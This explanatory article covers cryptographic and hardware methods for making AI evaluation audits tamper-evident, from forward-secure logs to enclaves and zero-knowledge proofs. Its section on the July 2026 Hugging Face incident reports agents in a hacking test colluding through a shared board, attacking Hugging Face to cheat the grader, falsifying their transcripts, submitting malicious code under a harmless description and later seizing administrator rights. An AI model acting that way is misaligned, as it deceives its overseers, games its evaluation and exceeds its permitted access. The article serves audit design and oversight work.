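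Linked timestamps reduce the need to trust the timestamping authority. The authority puts all the hashes it receives into a chain or a tree and regularly publishes the latest value somewhere it can't alter, such as a newspaper. To backdate a document, the authority would have to insert the document's hash without changing a value already in print. Crosby and Wallach show that their tree can provide this service. The keeper publishes the root at the end of each round, and a client can obtain a proof of its document's round and position. Readers can then verify the proof without the keeper's help.

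If rounds last a day, the date is accurate only to the day, so it can't show that an auditor wrote the plan in the morning before starting the runs that afternoon. Recording the plan first and then the transcripts in the same log helps, because their positions show the order in which they were added.

A timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain time, but the document may be much older. To show that it is recent, the auditor can include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a root printed in that morning's newspaper. The transcript file must then have been assembled after the newspaper came out, though the run it records could still be older. An auditor could secretly run the whole test, see 12 successes, pick a convenient threshold, log the plan and only then log the transcripts, and all the hashes and dates would still be valid.

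### When someone steals a key or takes over the machine

A thief who steals the auditor's signing key in March can sign a false report dated January, and the signature will be valid. But the real January report has a timestamp or cosignature from January, which the thief can't obtain for the false one. Readers who know when the theft occurred can accept signatures with outside evidence of an earlier date and reject the rest. If the thief steals the log's key and signs an altered history, witnesses will refuse to cosign it because it conflicts with the checkpoint they last signed.

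A hacker, an employee of the developer, or an AI agent that breaks out of its sandbox during a test might instead take over the machine that writes the log. Ordinary signatures don't protect earlier records in this case, because the intruder can use the key on the machine to sign replacements. Forward-secure logging changes the key after every entry and destroys the old one. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) gave the general theory. Its central tool is a generator that turns the current secret into a key for immediate use and a new secret for the next period. Someone who steals the current secret cannot work out any of the earlier keys. Bellare and Yee built encryption and authentication from this generator and applied the authentication to access logs on machines vulnerable to intruders.

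Schneier and Kelsey designed a complete log on the same principle. The logging machine begins with a secret key, *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it then takes four steps:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from *A*ⱼ.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain, which gives the link *Y*ⱼ.
3. It computes a message authentication code for *Y*ⱼ with the key *A*ⱼ. This is a short value that only someone with the key can compute or check.
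4. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", *A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine after entry 60. The machine holds *A*₆₁, but the intruder can't run the hash function backwards to get *A*₆₀. The intruder can delete earlier entries, but can't read them or write convincing replacements. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can recompute every key and detect the damage when it next receives the log. If the intruder gets in just before the logging machine erases *A*₆₀, entry 60 loses its protection too.

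Schneier and Kelsey also had to stop an intruder from claiming that the missing entries never existed. When the machine opens a log, it registers the log with the trusted machine, so nobody can later delete the whole file and say that logging never began. When it closes the log, it writes a final entry and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives after entry 60 cannot cut the log back to entry 50 and add a valid final entry there, because the key for that position is gone.

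They acknowledge that no cryptography can stop an intruder from controlling what the machine writes after the break-in, or stop someone from deleting files. They also say that the scheme is worth having only when the machine lacks a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, because otherwise it could send each entry there as it is written. Most AI audits run on machines with internet access, so sending a root to witnesses every few minutes is simpler and protects against more people. Forward-secure logs are better suited to a test on an isolated machine inside a developer's secure facility, where the auditor may be able to take the log out only once a day.

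They also do little to restrain a dishonest auditor. Anyone who holds *A*₀ can compute all the later keys and forge the whole log, so if the auditor runs the trusted machine, outsiders still have to trust the auditor. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to let people check entries without being able to forge them. Even then, an auditor who secretly keeps the old keys can rewrite past entries. Crosby and Wallach prefer to assume an untrustworthy keeper for this kind of reason. The two approaches work well together, with forward-secure keys protecting the entries made since the last checkpoint and witnesses protecting everything before it.

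### Standards that could carry audit records

An auditor who wants to use these methods can use an existing format. The closest fit is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard. This is the first level of the IETF's formal standards, and many widely used internet protocols have never gone beyond it.

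In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration rules, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. For an AI audit, the issuer would be the auditor, the product would be a specific version of a model, and the statement could be the plan, the verdict or the root of a tree of transcripts. Issuers may encrypt their statements, so an auditor could register a plan and keep it confidential. Each statement can name its subject, which lets a reader look up everything that an auditor has registered about one model. The reader could then discover that an auditor had registered two different thresholds, provided that both statements named the same subject.

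Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard for software supply chains, though they say it applies to others too. It requires every service to support inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. This matters for audits because a receipt with only an inclusion proof shows that the auditor's statement was in some version of the log, but doesn't rule out a split view. An auditor should therefore choose a service that offers consistency proofs and has outside witnesses. The standard also doesn't specify how to store the statements, so the auditor still has to keep the transcripts somewhere safe.

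Some companion documents are unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a status list from late November 2026, a specification of how software should communicate with a transparency service was with the editors for publication. One receipt format was awaiting a decision by the IETF's steering group in December, and another was a new working-group draft. The list also has 39 related documents, several of them directly about AI, including proposals for registering an evaluation's criteria before the run, recording agents' runs, and handling measurements by third parties. These are drafts by individuals, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has endorsed none of them, so an auditor who built on one today might have to change approach later.

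Certificate Transparency has been in use the longest, but its logs accept only website certificates, so an auditor could reuse its design but not its logs. Version 2.0 was published as RFC 9162, which is Experimental and not a formal standard. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses, comes from a community project and has no IETF status, although working software exists. *siglog 0.1.0*, a small log server, includes a witness that follows a companion specification, and Sigsum builds cosigning into the log. An auditor could combine SCITT statements with such witnesses, but would have to agree on the details with both the service and the witnesses.

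### Which mechanism detects which attack

| Attacker | Action | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Changes the threshold after seeing the results | A salted commitment to the plan, published before the runs |
| Auditor | Makes several commitments and opens only one | A public log of all the auditor's commitments, if they name the same audit |
| Auditor | Edits a transcript and recomputes every later hash | An earlier root held by an outsider |
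| Auditor | Shows two readers different logs | Readers who compare signed roots, or a sufficient number of honest witnesses |
| Auditor | Writes a plan today and gives it last month's date | The lack of a timestamp or cosignature from last month |
| Timestamping authority | Backdates a document | Linked timestamps with regularly published values |
| Thief with the auditor's signing key | Signs a false report with an old date | The lack of a timestamp or cosignature from that date |
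| Thief with the log's key | Signs an altered history | Witnesses, when they ask for a consistency proof |
| Intruder on the logging machine | Alters or deletes entries from before the break-in | A forward-secure log, when the trusted machine next checks it |
| Intruder on the logging machine | Writes false entries after the break-in | None of these mechanisms |
| Auditor or developer | Leaves out a run, or records something false from the start | None of these mechanisms |

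## Missing records and records that were false from the start

None of the mechanisms described so far reveals a run that the auditor never logged or an entry that was false when it was logged. To find these faults, people have to compare the log with what the auditor promised before the audit, counts that someone else kept, and other records of the same events.

### Reporting the lowest of several batches

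Suppose the model in the invented audit truly succeeds 20% of the time, which is exactly the danger threshold. If every run has the same independent chance of success, the probability of 12 or fewer successes in 100 runs is

Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(100 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 12,

which comes to about 2.5%. An auditor who runs one batch and reports it will therefore seldom get a result this misleading. But if the auditor runs five batches and reports only the lowest, the probability is

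1 − (1 − 0.025)⁵ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. With 27 batches it is about 50%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes very low results somewhat rarer, but choosing the lowest batch still biases the result in the same direction.

Every transcript in the reported batch is genuine, so a reader who checks all 100 will find nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the batches are combined. The plan in the invented audit required the upper end of Wilson's interval to be below 20%. If the five batches produced 12, 19, 21, 22 and 24 successes, the lowest batch passes with an upper end of 19.8%. The full result is 98 out of 500, or 19.6%, and it fails because its upper end is 23.3%.

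The auditor may not intend to deceive anyone. After a first batch with 22 successes, an auditor might find a bug in the harness, fix it and start again. After a second batch with 21, they might find another. There are usually more bugs to find, and an auditor who expects a low result will search harder for them after a high one.

A developer can commission audits from five honest auditors and publish only the most favourable. An outsider can detect this only if each auditor registers the engagement when it begins and later registers how it ended, even if the developer cancelled it. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

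### Numbered runs and counts from outside

A commitment to the plan prevents this kind of selection only if the plan fixes the number of runs and the rule for repeating them. The auditor can then log the audit so that gaps are visible:

1. Before the first run, the auditor publishes a commitment to a plan for one batch of 100 runs, numbered 1 to 100, on a named version of the model.
2. Before each run starts, the auditor logs its number and gets a cosignature from a witness.
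3. Each run must end in one of a fixed list of outcomes, such as completed, crashed, out of budget or stopped by the auditor. If the auditor logs no outcome by a deadline, readers count the run as missing.
4. A repeated run gets a new number, and its entry names the run it replaces and the reason.
5. A closing entry gives the total number of runs started, and the witness accepts nothing further for that audit.

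The third rule prevents an auditor from quietly abandoning runs that are going too well. Suppose the true success rate is 20% and the auditor stops half of the runs that are about to succeed, calls them crashes and repeats them. The rate among completed runs falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, and the auditor would start about 111 runs to complete 100. A reader cannot detect this from the 100 completed transcripts alone, but with a list of the 11 crashes, the reader can open those transcripts too and find that the model was close to succeeding every time.

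Readers can also test how much the unfinished runs could change the result by counting them all as successes. With its three crashes counted this way, the invented audit would have 15 successes in 103 runs, or 14.6%. That is still well below 20%, but the upper end of Wilson's interval rises to 22.6%, above the limit in the plan, so the three error messages are worth reading.

None of this reveals a run that the auditor did on another machine and never numbered. An outside count of runs helps only if it comes from someone who controls something every run needs, most obviously the model itself. When an auditor uses a model over the internet, the developer's servers process every request and can count the tokens. If the auditor's logs for 103 runs add up to 50 million tokens but the servers counted 250 million, someone has to explain the difference. Some of it may come from legitimate trial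 runs, which auditors need to set up their software, but they can log those too and label them as trials.

The developer may be willing to overlook four missing batches if the fifth makes its model look safe. It should therefore send the count to a witness every day, before anyone knows the final result. A stricter arrangement would route the auditor's requests to the model through a gateway run by the witness, which would refuse any request without a valid run number. If the auditor has a copy of the model's weights, however, no outsider sees the requests, and a reliable count would have to come from the hardware that runs the model.

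An auditor can also try out tasks before committing to a plan. To make this less useful, the plan could name a pool of 1,000 tasks and a rule that selects 100 of them using a public random number drawn the day after the commitment, such as a lottery result. The auditor could still try out the whole pool and then choose a convenient threshold, but couldn't pick an unusually easy or difficult batch.

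### Declared scope

Even if the log includes every run, individual records may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, on its own register of web pages. The register covered 3,413 public addresses, which Certisyn had observed 4,734 times. Hillier had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the readings had all stopped at the software's length limit, as mentioned earlier. For the other eight, the software had cut off a compressed page at the limit, and the part it kept grew beyond that size when unpacked.

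The hash of such a page still verifies, and witnessing it provides no information about the missing part. The 82 addresses are about 2.4% of the register. The figures come from a vendor examining its own product, so they show that this fault happens but are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. AI audits can have the same problem, since an Inspect log with shortened sandbox events verifies just as well as a full one.

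Hillier also looked at 298 pages whose hashes had changed between observations. In 294 of them, the length in bytes had not changed, so comparing only lengths would have missed nearly all the changes. A count of runs has a similar weakness. A witness who knows there should be 100 transcripts can notice that one is missing, but cannot tell from the count whether the auditor replaced a transcript before logging it.

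Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Hillier's remedy of attaching a declared scope to every record that the verdict depends on. It states whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what was excluded, with a reason for each type of exclusion. If a record has no declared scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed. The final report should give the share of important records that have a declared scope.

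In the invented audit, the declared scope of the results might read as follows:

- **Finished:** 100 runs finished and three crashed.
- **Population:** all 103 runs started under the registered plan, on the named version of the model.
- **Excluded:** the three crashed runs, because the test machine failed. The transcripts of these runs end at the point of failure.

A declared scope can be false, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want outsiders to be able to work out the exclusions again from the stated population. This requires a list of the whole population, including the excluded items. A reader can also look for signs of truncation, such as dozens of transcripts with exactly the same length.

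### Records that are false when made

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified it without being detected. An agent's own account of what it did gets 0. A log controlled by the model's provider gets 1, because the agent can't alter it but the provider can. A signed log with witnessed roots gets 2, because nobody can alter it unnoticed after the provider commits to it. Only grade 3 guards against a provider that invents records before committing to them, and it requires hardware that attests to the code that produced the record.

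The witnessed logs described so far therefore reach grade 2 at best. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model of audits, only 12 of 64 possible audit designs give any protection in the worst case once fabrication before commitment is included as a threat. This result follows mainly from how they define the grades, and they chose the model's other inputs themselves, so it is not an estimate of how often real audits fail. It does show how much an audit's protection depends on whether anyone has a motive to fabricate records. Witnesses alone are not enough if a developer controls the machines and wants a favourable verdict.

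The system under examination can also falsify records. This happened during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the investigators had to deal with missing records as well.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. By mistake, perhaps 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but many found a place where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the ExploitGym grader worked so that they could cheat it.

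The agents wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had followed the rules. This gave them a reason to falsify their own records.

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI supplied more evidence during the first and third visits:

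| Visit | Transcripts | Message entries | Completeness of the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | 150,000, then all 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | The same 1.2 million | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The same 1.2 million | A bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

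Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which is why they amount to only about 70,000 separate messages and files.

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the shared message board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches missed in the tracing, the first 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

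The test worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The 285 transcripts alone would not have shown that most of the activity was missing. The gap could have arisen without bad faith, because a keyword search finds only agents that used the expected words.

For the last visit, OpenAI supplied all ExploitGym transcripts from 7–13 July that came from the two models involved and mentioned the main message board. The investigators repeated the test on 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93. They matched six more to an agent but not to an action, and could not find the author of one. They concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages. With one miss in 100, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 5% missing, so "well over" is slightly optimistic based on the sample alone.

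The transcripts also had gaps, some from times when an agent's environment had been reset. A separate calculation put the activity lost in resets at around 3–4%. OpenAI withheld some of the reasoning behind this figure, so readers cannot check it fully. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

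Because of the missing material, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name and that some of the transcripts were false.

### Altered transcripts and unreliable readers

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained results that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise once someone looked at them, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. The later search, which was designed to find such cases, also missed some known ones, so the true number is probably higher.

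The investigators could not rule out more extensive falsification that left no trace. They thought it unlikely because they would have expected to also find some cases more serious than the small tests but short of a perfect forgery. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents would have improved gradually and left evidence of their failures. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, so a lack of motive does not explain why the investigators found so few cases.

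The volume of material made these faults harder to find. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attackers' view of events. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk told The New York Times, whose report The Indian Express republished, that the main problem was that the AI analysis "was very credulous".

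In a post in the archive of the newsletter The Code, an investigator defended the choice of AI readers by saying that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from them. The investigators also argued that people could not have done the work in the time available. These points explain the decision but don't make the findings more reliable. The investigators doubt that they would have noticed if the AI readers had wanted to protect the agents they were reading about.

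### The terms and the dispute over them

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models and their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. The period covered was 26 June to 13 July 2026, although almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had itself said that a thorough investigation should establish which safeguards were active.

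The investigators could read the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices, and they could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They could not question the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know what kind of gap to expect, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. Similar restrictions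 had already applied to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which covered OpenAI's safety tests for an earlier model. METR wrote it under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text.

The investigators defended the exercise mainly by pointing to what it had achieved. OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, made nine researchers available, and supplied a much fuller dataset after the first proved inadequate. The investigators called this an excellent precedent, and OpenAI told The New York Times that the collaboration set an important one. The investigators also admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

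Critics objected mainly to the investigation's scope. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, told The New York Times that it had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. His view carries some weight because Redwood took part in the investigation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that commercial secrecy does not justify limited access, since outside experts examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained that no law required oversight of such systems.

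The limits on the investigation's scope also weakened the evidence for the period it did cover, which strengthens the objection to them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it and could probably have edited or deleted old messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so to any important extent, but they had no transcripts from those later days and could not check. Verifying a record from one week therefore requires knowing who could change it in the following weeks.

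The three investigators learned far more than they would have by accepting the first 285 transcripts, and OpenAI deserves some credit for repeating their test and acting on the result. But the company could have refused. The investigators had asked for broader data after their first visit, and OpenAI chose to continue with what they already had because collecting more would take too long. It changed course only after they wrote in their second draft that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. If a later reviewer gets access to the same material, a hash held by an outsider would prove that nobody had changed the 1,300 transcripts since the hash was made, but the reviewer would still need the message test to judge what was missing.

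### Recording out of the auditee's reach

The agents often edited the logs they could reach inside their own environments. These edits didn't affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. Some agents worked out that a grader would probably use logs the agents couldn't change. The investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully altered an earlier entry in a real transcript, at least up to 13 July.

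An auditor should therefore record each run on a separate machine, with accounts and keys that the system under test cannot use. That machine should accept new entries but provide no way to edit or delete old ones, and it should send roots to witnesses throughout the run. If the developer is also under examination, its staff should not be able to change the entries either.

Separate recording would not have prevented the 96 falsified transcripts, because a protected log still stores whatever the system under test sends to it. To detect a false entry, the auditor needs a record of the same event from another source. If a transcript shows that an agent sent a request to a server, the network equipment that carried the request and the server that received it should each have a record of it. An agent that falsifies its own transcript would also have to alter those records to avoid detection.

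The sources need to be independent, and two files with different names may not be. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a checking program that reads its data through the same software as the system it checks will inherit that software's faults, including any limit on how much it reads. Published accounts can also share a source. OpenAI released its report on the same day as the investigators released theirs, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI's report included several new details. But that report also drew on the investigators' findings, so agreement between the two is not always independent confirmation. Hugging Face's records are better evidence on some points. For example, the company said it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access around then.

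An auditor can compare large records by sampling, as the investigators did. If 3% of the entries in one log are missing from another, a random sample of 100 entries will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Two logs can also give an estimate of what both have missed. If one contains *a* runs, the other contains *b*, and *m* runs appear in both, the total is approximately

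*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*.

Suppose the harness recorded 80 runs, the network gateway recorded 90, and 72 appear in both. The estimated total is 80 × 90 / 72, or 100. Together, the logs contain 98 different runs, so about two are probably missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The calculation assumes that the two logs lose runs independently. If the same power failure wipes entries from both, or someone deletes the same runs from each, the estimate will be too low.

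When two records disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement does not show which. A wrong clock or a lost network connection can cause a mismatch as easily as a forgery can, so the auditor has to investigate each one and log the explanation. In the invented audit, the most useful check would be to compare the transcripts with the records of the machines that the model was trying to break into. If the transcripts show 12 successful break-ins but the target machines recorded 13, the auditor should begin with the run behind the thirteenth, because the success may have been left out of its transcript.

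## Proving how an evaluation result was produced

A developer that runs an evaluation on its own machines can invent the transcripts before committing them to a log, or test a weaker model than the one it sells. Witnessed logs would preserve the false records. An outsider could rerun the evaluation, but developers usually keep their models' weights secret and auditors keep their tests secret. Specialised hardware can avoid the need for a rerun by signing a statement of which software it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a calculation was correct, but the method is still too slow for large models.

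### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never holds. The machine's owner can start the enclave or switch it off, but can't read its contents or change them unnoticed. Early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones from Intel, AMD and Amazon hold a whole virtual machine (a complete operating system with its programs) and have enough memory for an AI model.

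Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software is running inside an enclave. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. The hardware then signs a report containing this hash, called the measurement, with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the report's recipient. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match software the recipient has approved, and the report must contain a random number the recipient has just supplied, which rules out an old report.

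A measurement, which is a hash of the software, is useful only if somebody has read that software. An outsider therefore needs the source code and build instructions to build the software and check whether its hash matches.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied enclaves to AI evaluations. Their protocol is for a developer that won't reveal its model and an auditor who won't reveal the test, working on a machine whose owner neither of them trusts. The auditor first agrees the test code and data with a regulator. The audit then runs as follows:

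1. A new enclave starts from a published software image and creates a public key and a secret key. The hardware signs an attestation of the image and the public key, and the enclave publishes it.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
3. The auditor does the same with the test code and data.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the enclave's own software.
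5. The test code produces a single aggregate result, *R*.
6. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs an attestation that ties these hashes to *R*.
7. The enclave publishes *R* and the attestation in a transparency log, then shuts down.

The public can see the enclave's software, the hashes, the result and the attestation, but never the weights or the test questions.

For step 6, Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation covers *R*, but their pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing function and publishes *R* separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, the attestation would prove that the test had run on the model but leave the score unsigned, so someone could change 20 successes to 12 before the score reached the log. Including *R* in the signed data would fix this.

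The protocol also has an optional stage before the audit, for models too large for the enclave. A separate enclave compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and attests to the hashes of the original and compressed versions. This proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If compression makes the model less capable, the compressed version could score below the threshold in an audit even though the original is dangerous.

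After the audit, the developer can serve the model to the public from another enclave. This enclave compares the loaded model's hash with the one in the audit's attestation and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. Users can check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested, which a log of the audit alone cannot show. A user who receives a harmful answer can also take the answer and its attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

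The protocol makes it hard for a developer to repeat the audit secretly until the score is good, because each new enclave has its own key and the auditor has to encrypt the test again for that key. But an auditor who cooperated with the developer could run five audits, and the machine's owner could block the network connection whenever the score was bad. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication, so a reader still needs numbered runs, registered in advance, to know how many audits took place.

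### The prototype's speed and price

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarization), and ToxicChat (a test for toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S, the kind of graphics processor (GPU) that usually runs AI models.

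| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these prices, generating a token in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. Most of the remaining gap comes from running the model without a GPU.

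This is fast enough for 500 short questions but too slow for evaluating agents. An audit that required a model to generate 50 million tokens would take one such enclave about ten months, compared with about three days for the GPU.

The three setups with the compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute small differences like these to randomness in how the model generates text. An attested score is therefore still a single sample, with the usual margin of error.

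### Enclaves that include GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a much smaller penalty. They ran the same jobs with protection on and then off, on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Protection cut text generation speed by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with unmodified software. It cut training speed by 10–13%. A model with 229 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as the prototype's Llama, lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

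The penalty varies so much because protection slows communication, while the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed. Sending one instruction from the main processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, sending them one at a time made the protected version 2.4 times slower. Sending the whole step as one package cut the penalty to 4%.

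Asad and Grunseid's tests also show that eight B200 GPUs can work together under protection. *Attestable Audits* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) both state that protected GPUs cannot yet share a workload, which is now out of date. The 2026 paper suggests using enclaves to verify that a specific safety evaluation ran and gave a specific result, but it concentrates on Nvidia's older H100.

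Asad and Grunseid are from Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent measurements would be welcome. They assumed the hardware was secure, and did not measure how long attestation takes or test models spread over several machines. But if their figures are roughly right, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested evaluation of a model that fits on one machine.

### A score without transcripts

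*Attestable Audits* outputs only one aggregate result, even on faster hardware. In the invented audit, the public would receive the number 12, some hashes and a signature. The enclave would shut down without releasing the 88 failed transcripts, so nobody could find out whether the model had failed because it couldn't do the tasks, refused to do them or had a broken tool.

The HAL ranking counted one agent's ungraded runs as failures. An enclave running the same software would have attested to the same misleading score. Liu could find the fault only because HAL had published the files for individual runs.

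The protocol could keep this evidence with a modest change. The test code could save every transcript, build a Merkle tree from the transcripts, include its root in the attestation, and encrypt the transcripts for the auditor and the regulator. A later reviewer could then read the 88 failures and verify that the attested software had recorded them. Somebody would have to store the transcripts safely, since they would reveal the test questions and perhaps dangerous information.

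### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an evaluation, the statement might be that a model whose weights have a certain hash gave certain answers to certain questions. The proof relies on mathematics, so the reader doesn't have to trust a chip maker. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for proving that a reported score came from the declared test data, model and procedure.

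South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented what they called the first complete demonstration for arbitrary models. It has four steps:

1. The developer converts the model into an arithmetic circuit, which is a fixed sequence of simple operations that reproduces the model's calculations. A setup procedure turns the circuit into a proving key, *pk*, and a verification key.
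2. The developer runs the model normally on the test and saves each input *x* and output *y*.
3. For each pair, the developer computes a proof, π = Prove(*pk*, *W*, *x*, *y*). The weights *W* stay secret, but the proof contains their hash.
4. The developer publishes the proofs, and anyone with the verification key can check them. Checking usually takes far less computation than proving.

The developer can publish these proofs in several ways. If it publishes every output with its proof, outsiders can calculate other statistics. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose high overall accuracy conceals much worse results for some groups. Publishing only a proof of the overall accuracy prevents competitors from using the outputs to train a copy of the model, but it also prevents reviewers from examining the failures.

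The models in this demonstration were small, ranging from networks that recognise handwritten digits to nanoGPT, a language model patterned on OpenAI's GPT-2. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. The developer can compute these proofs in parallel and after the model has answered, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. A proof of the final score must also cover the grader. This is simple for multiple-choice questions but much harder for coding tasks, where the grader has to run the program the model wrote.

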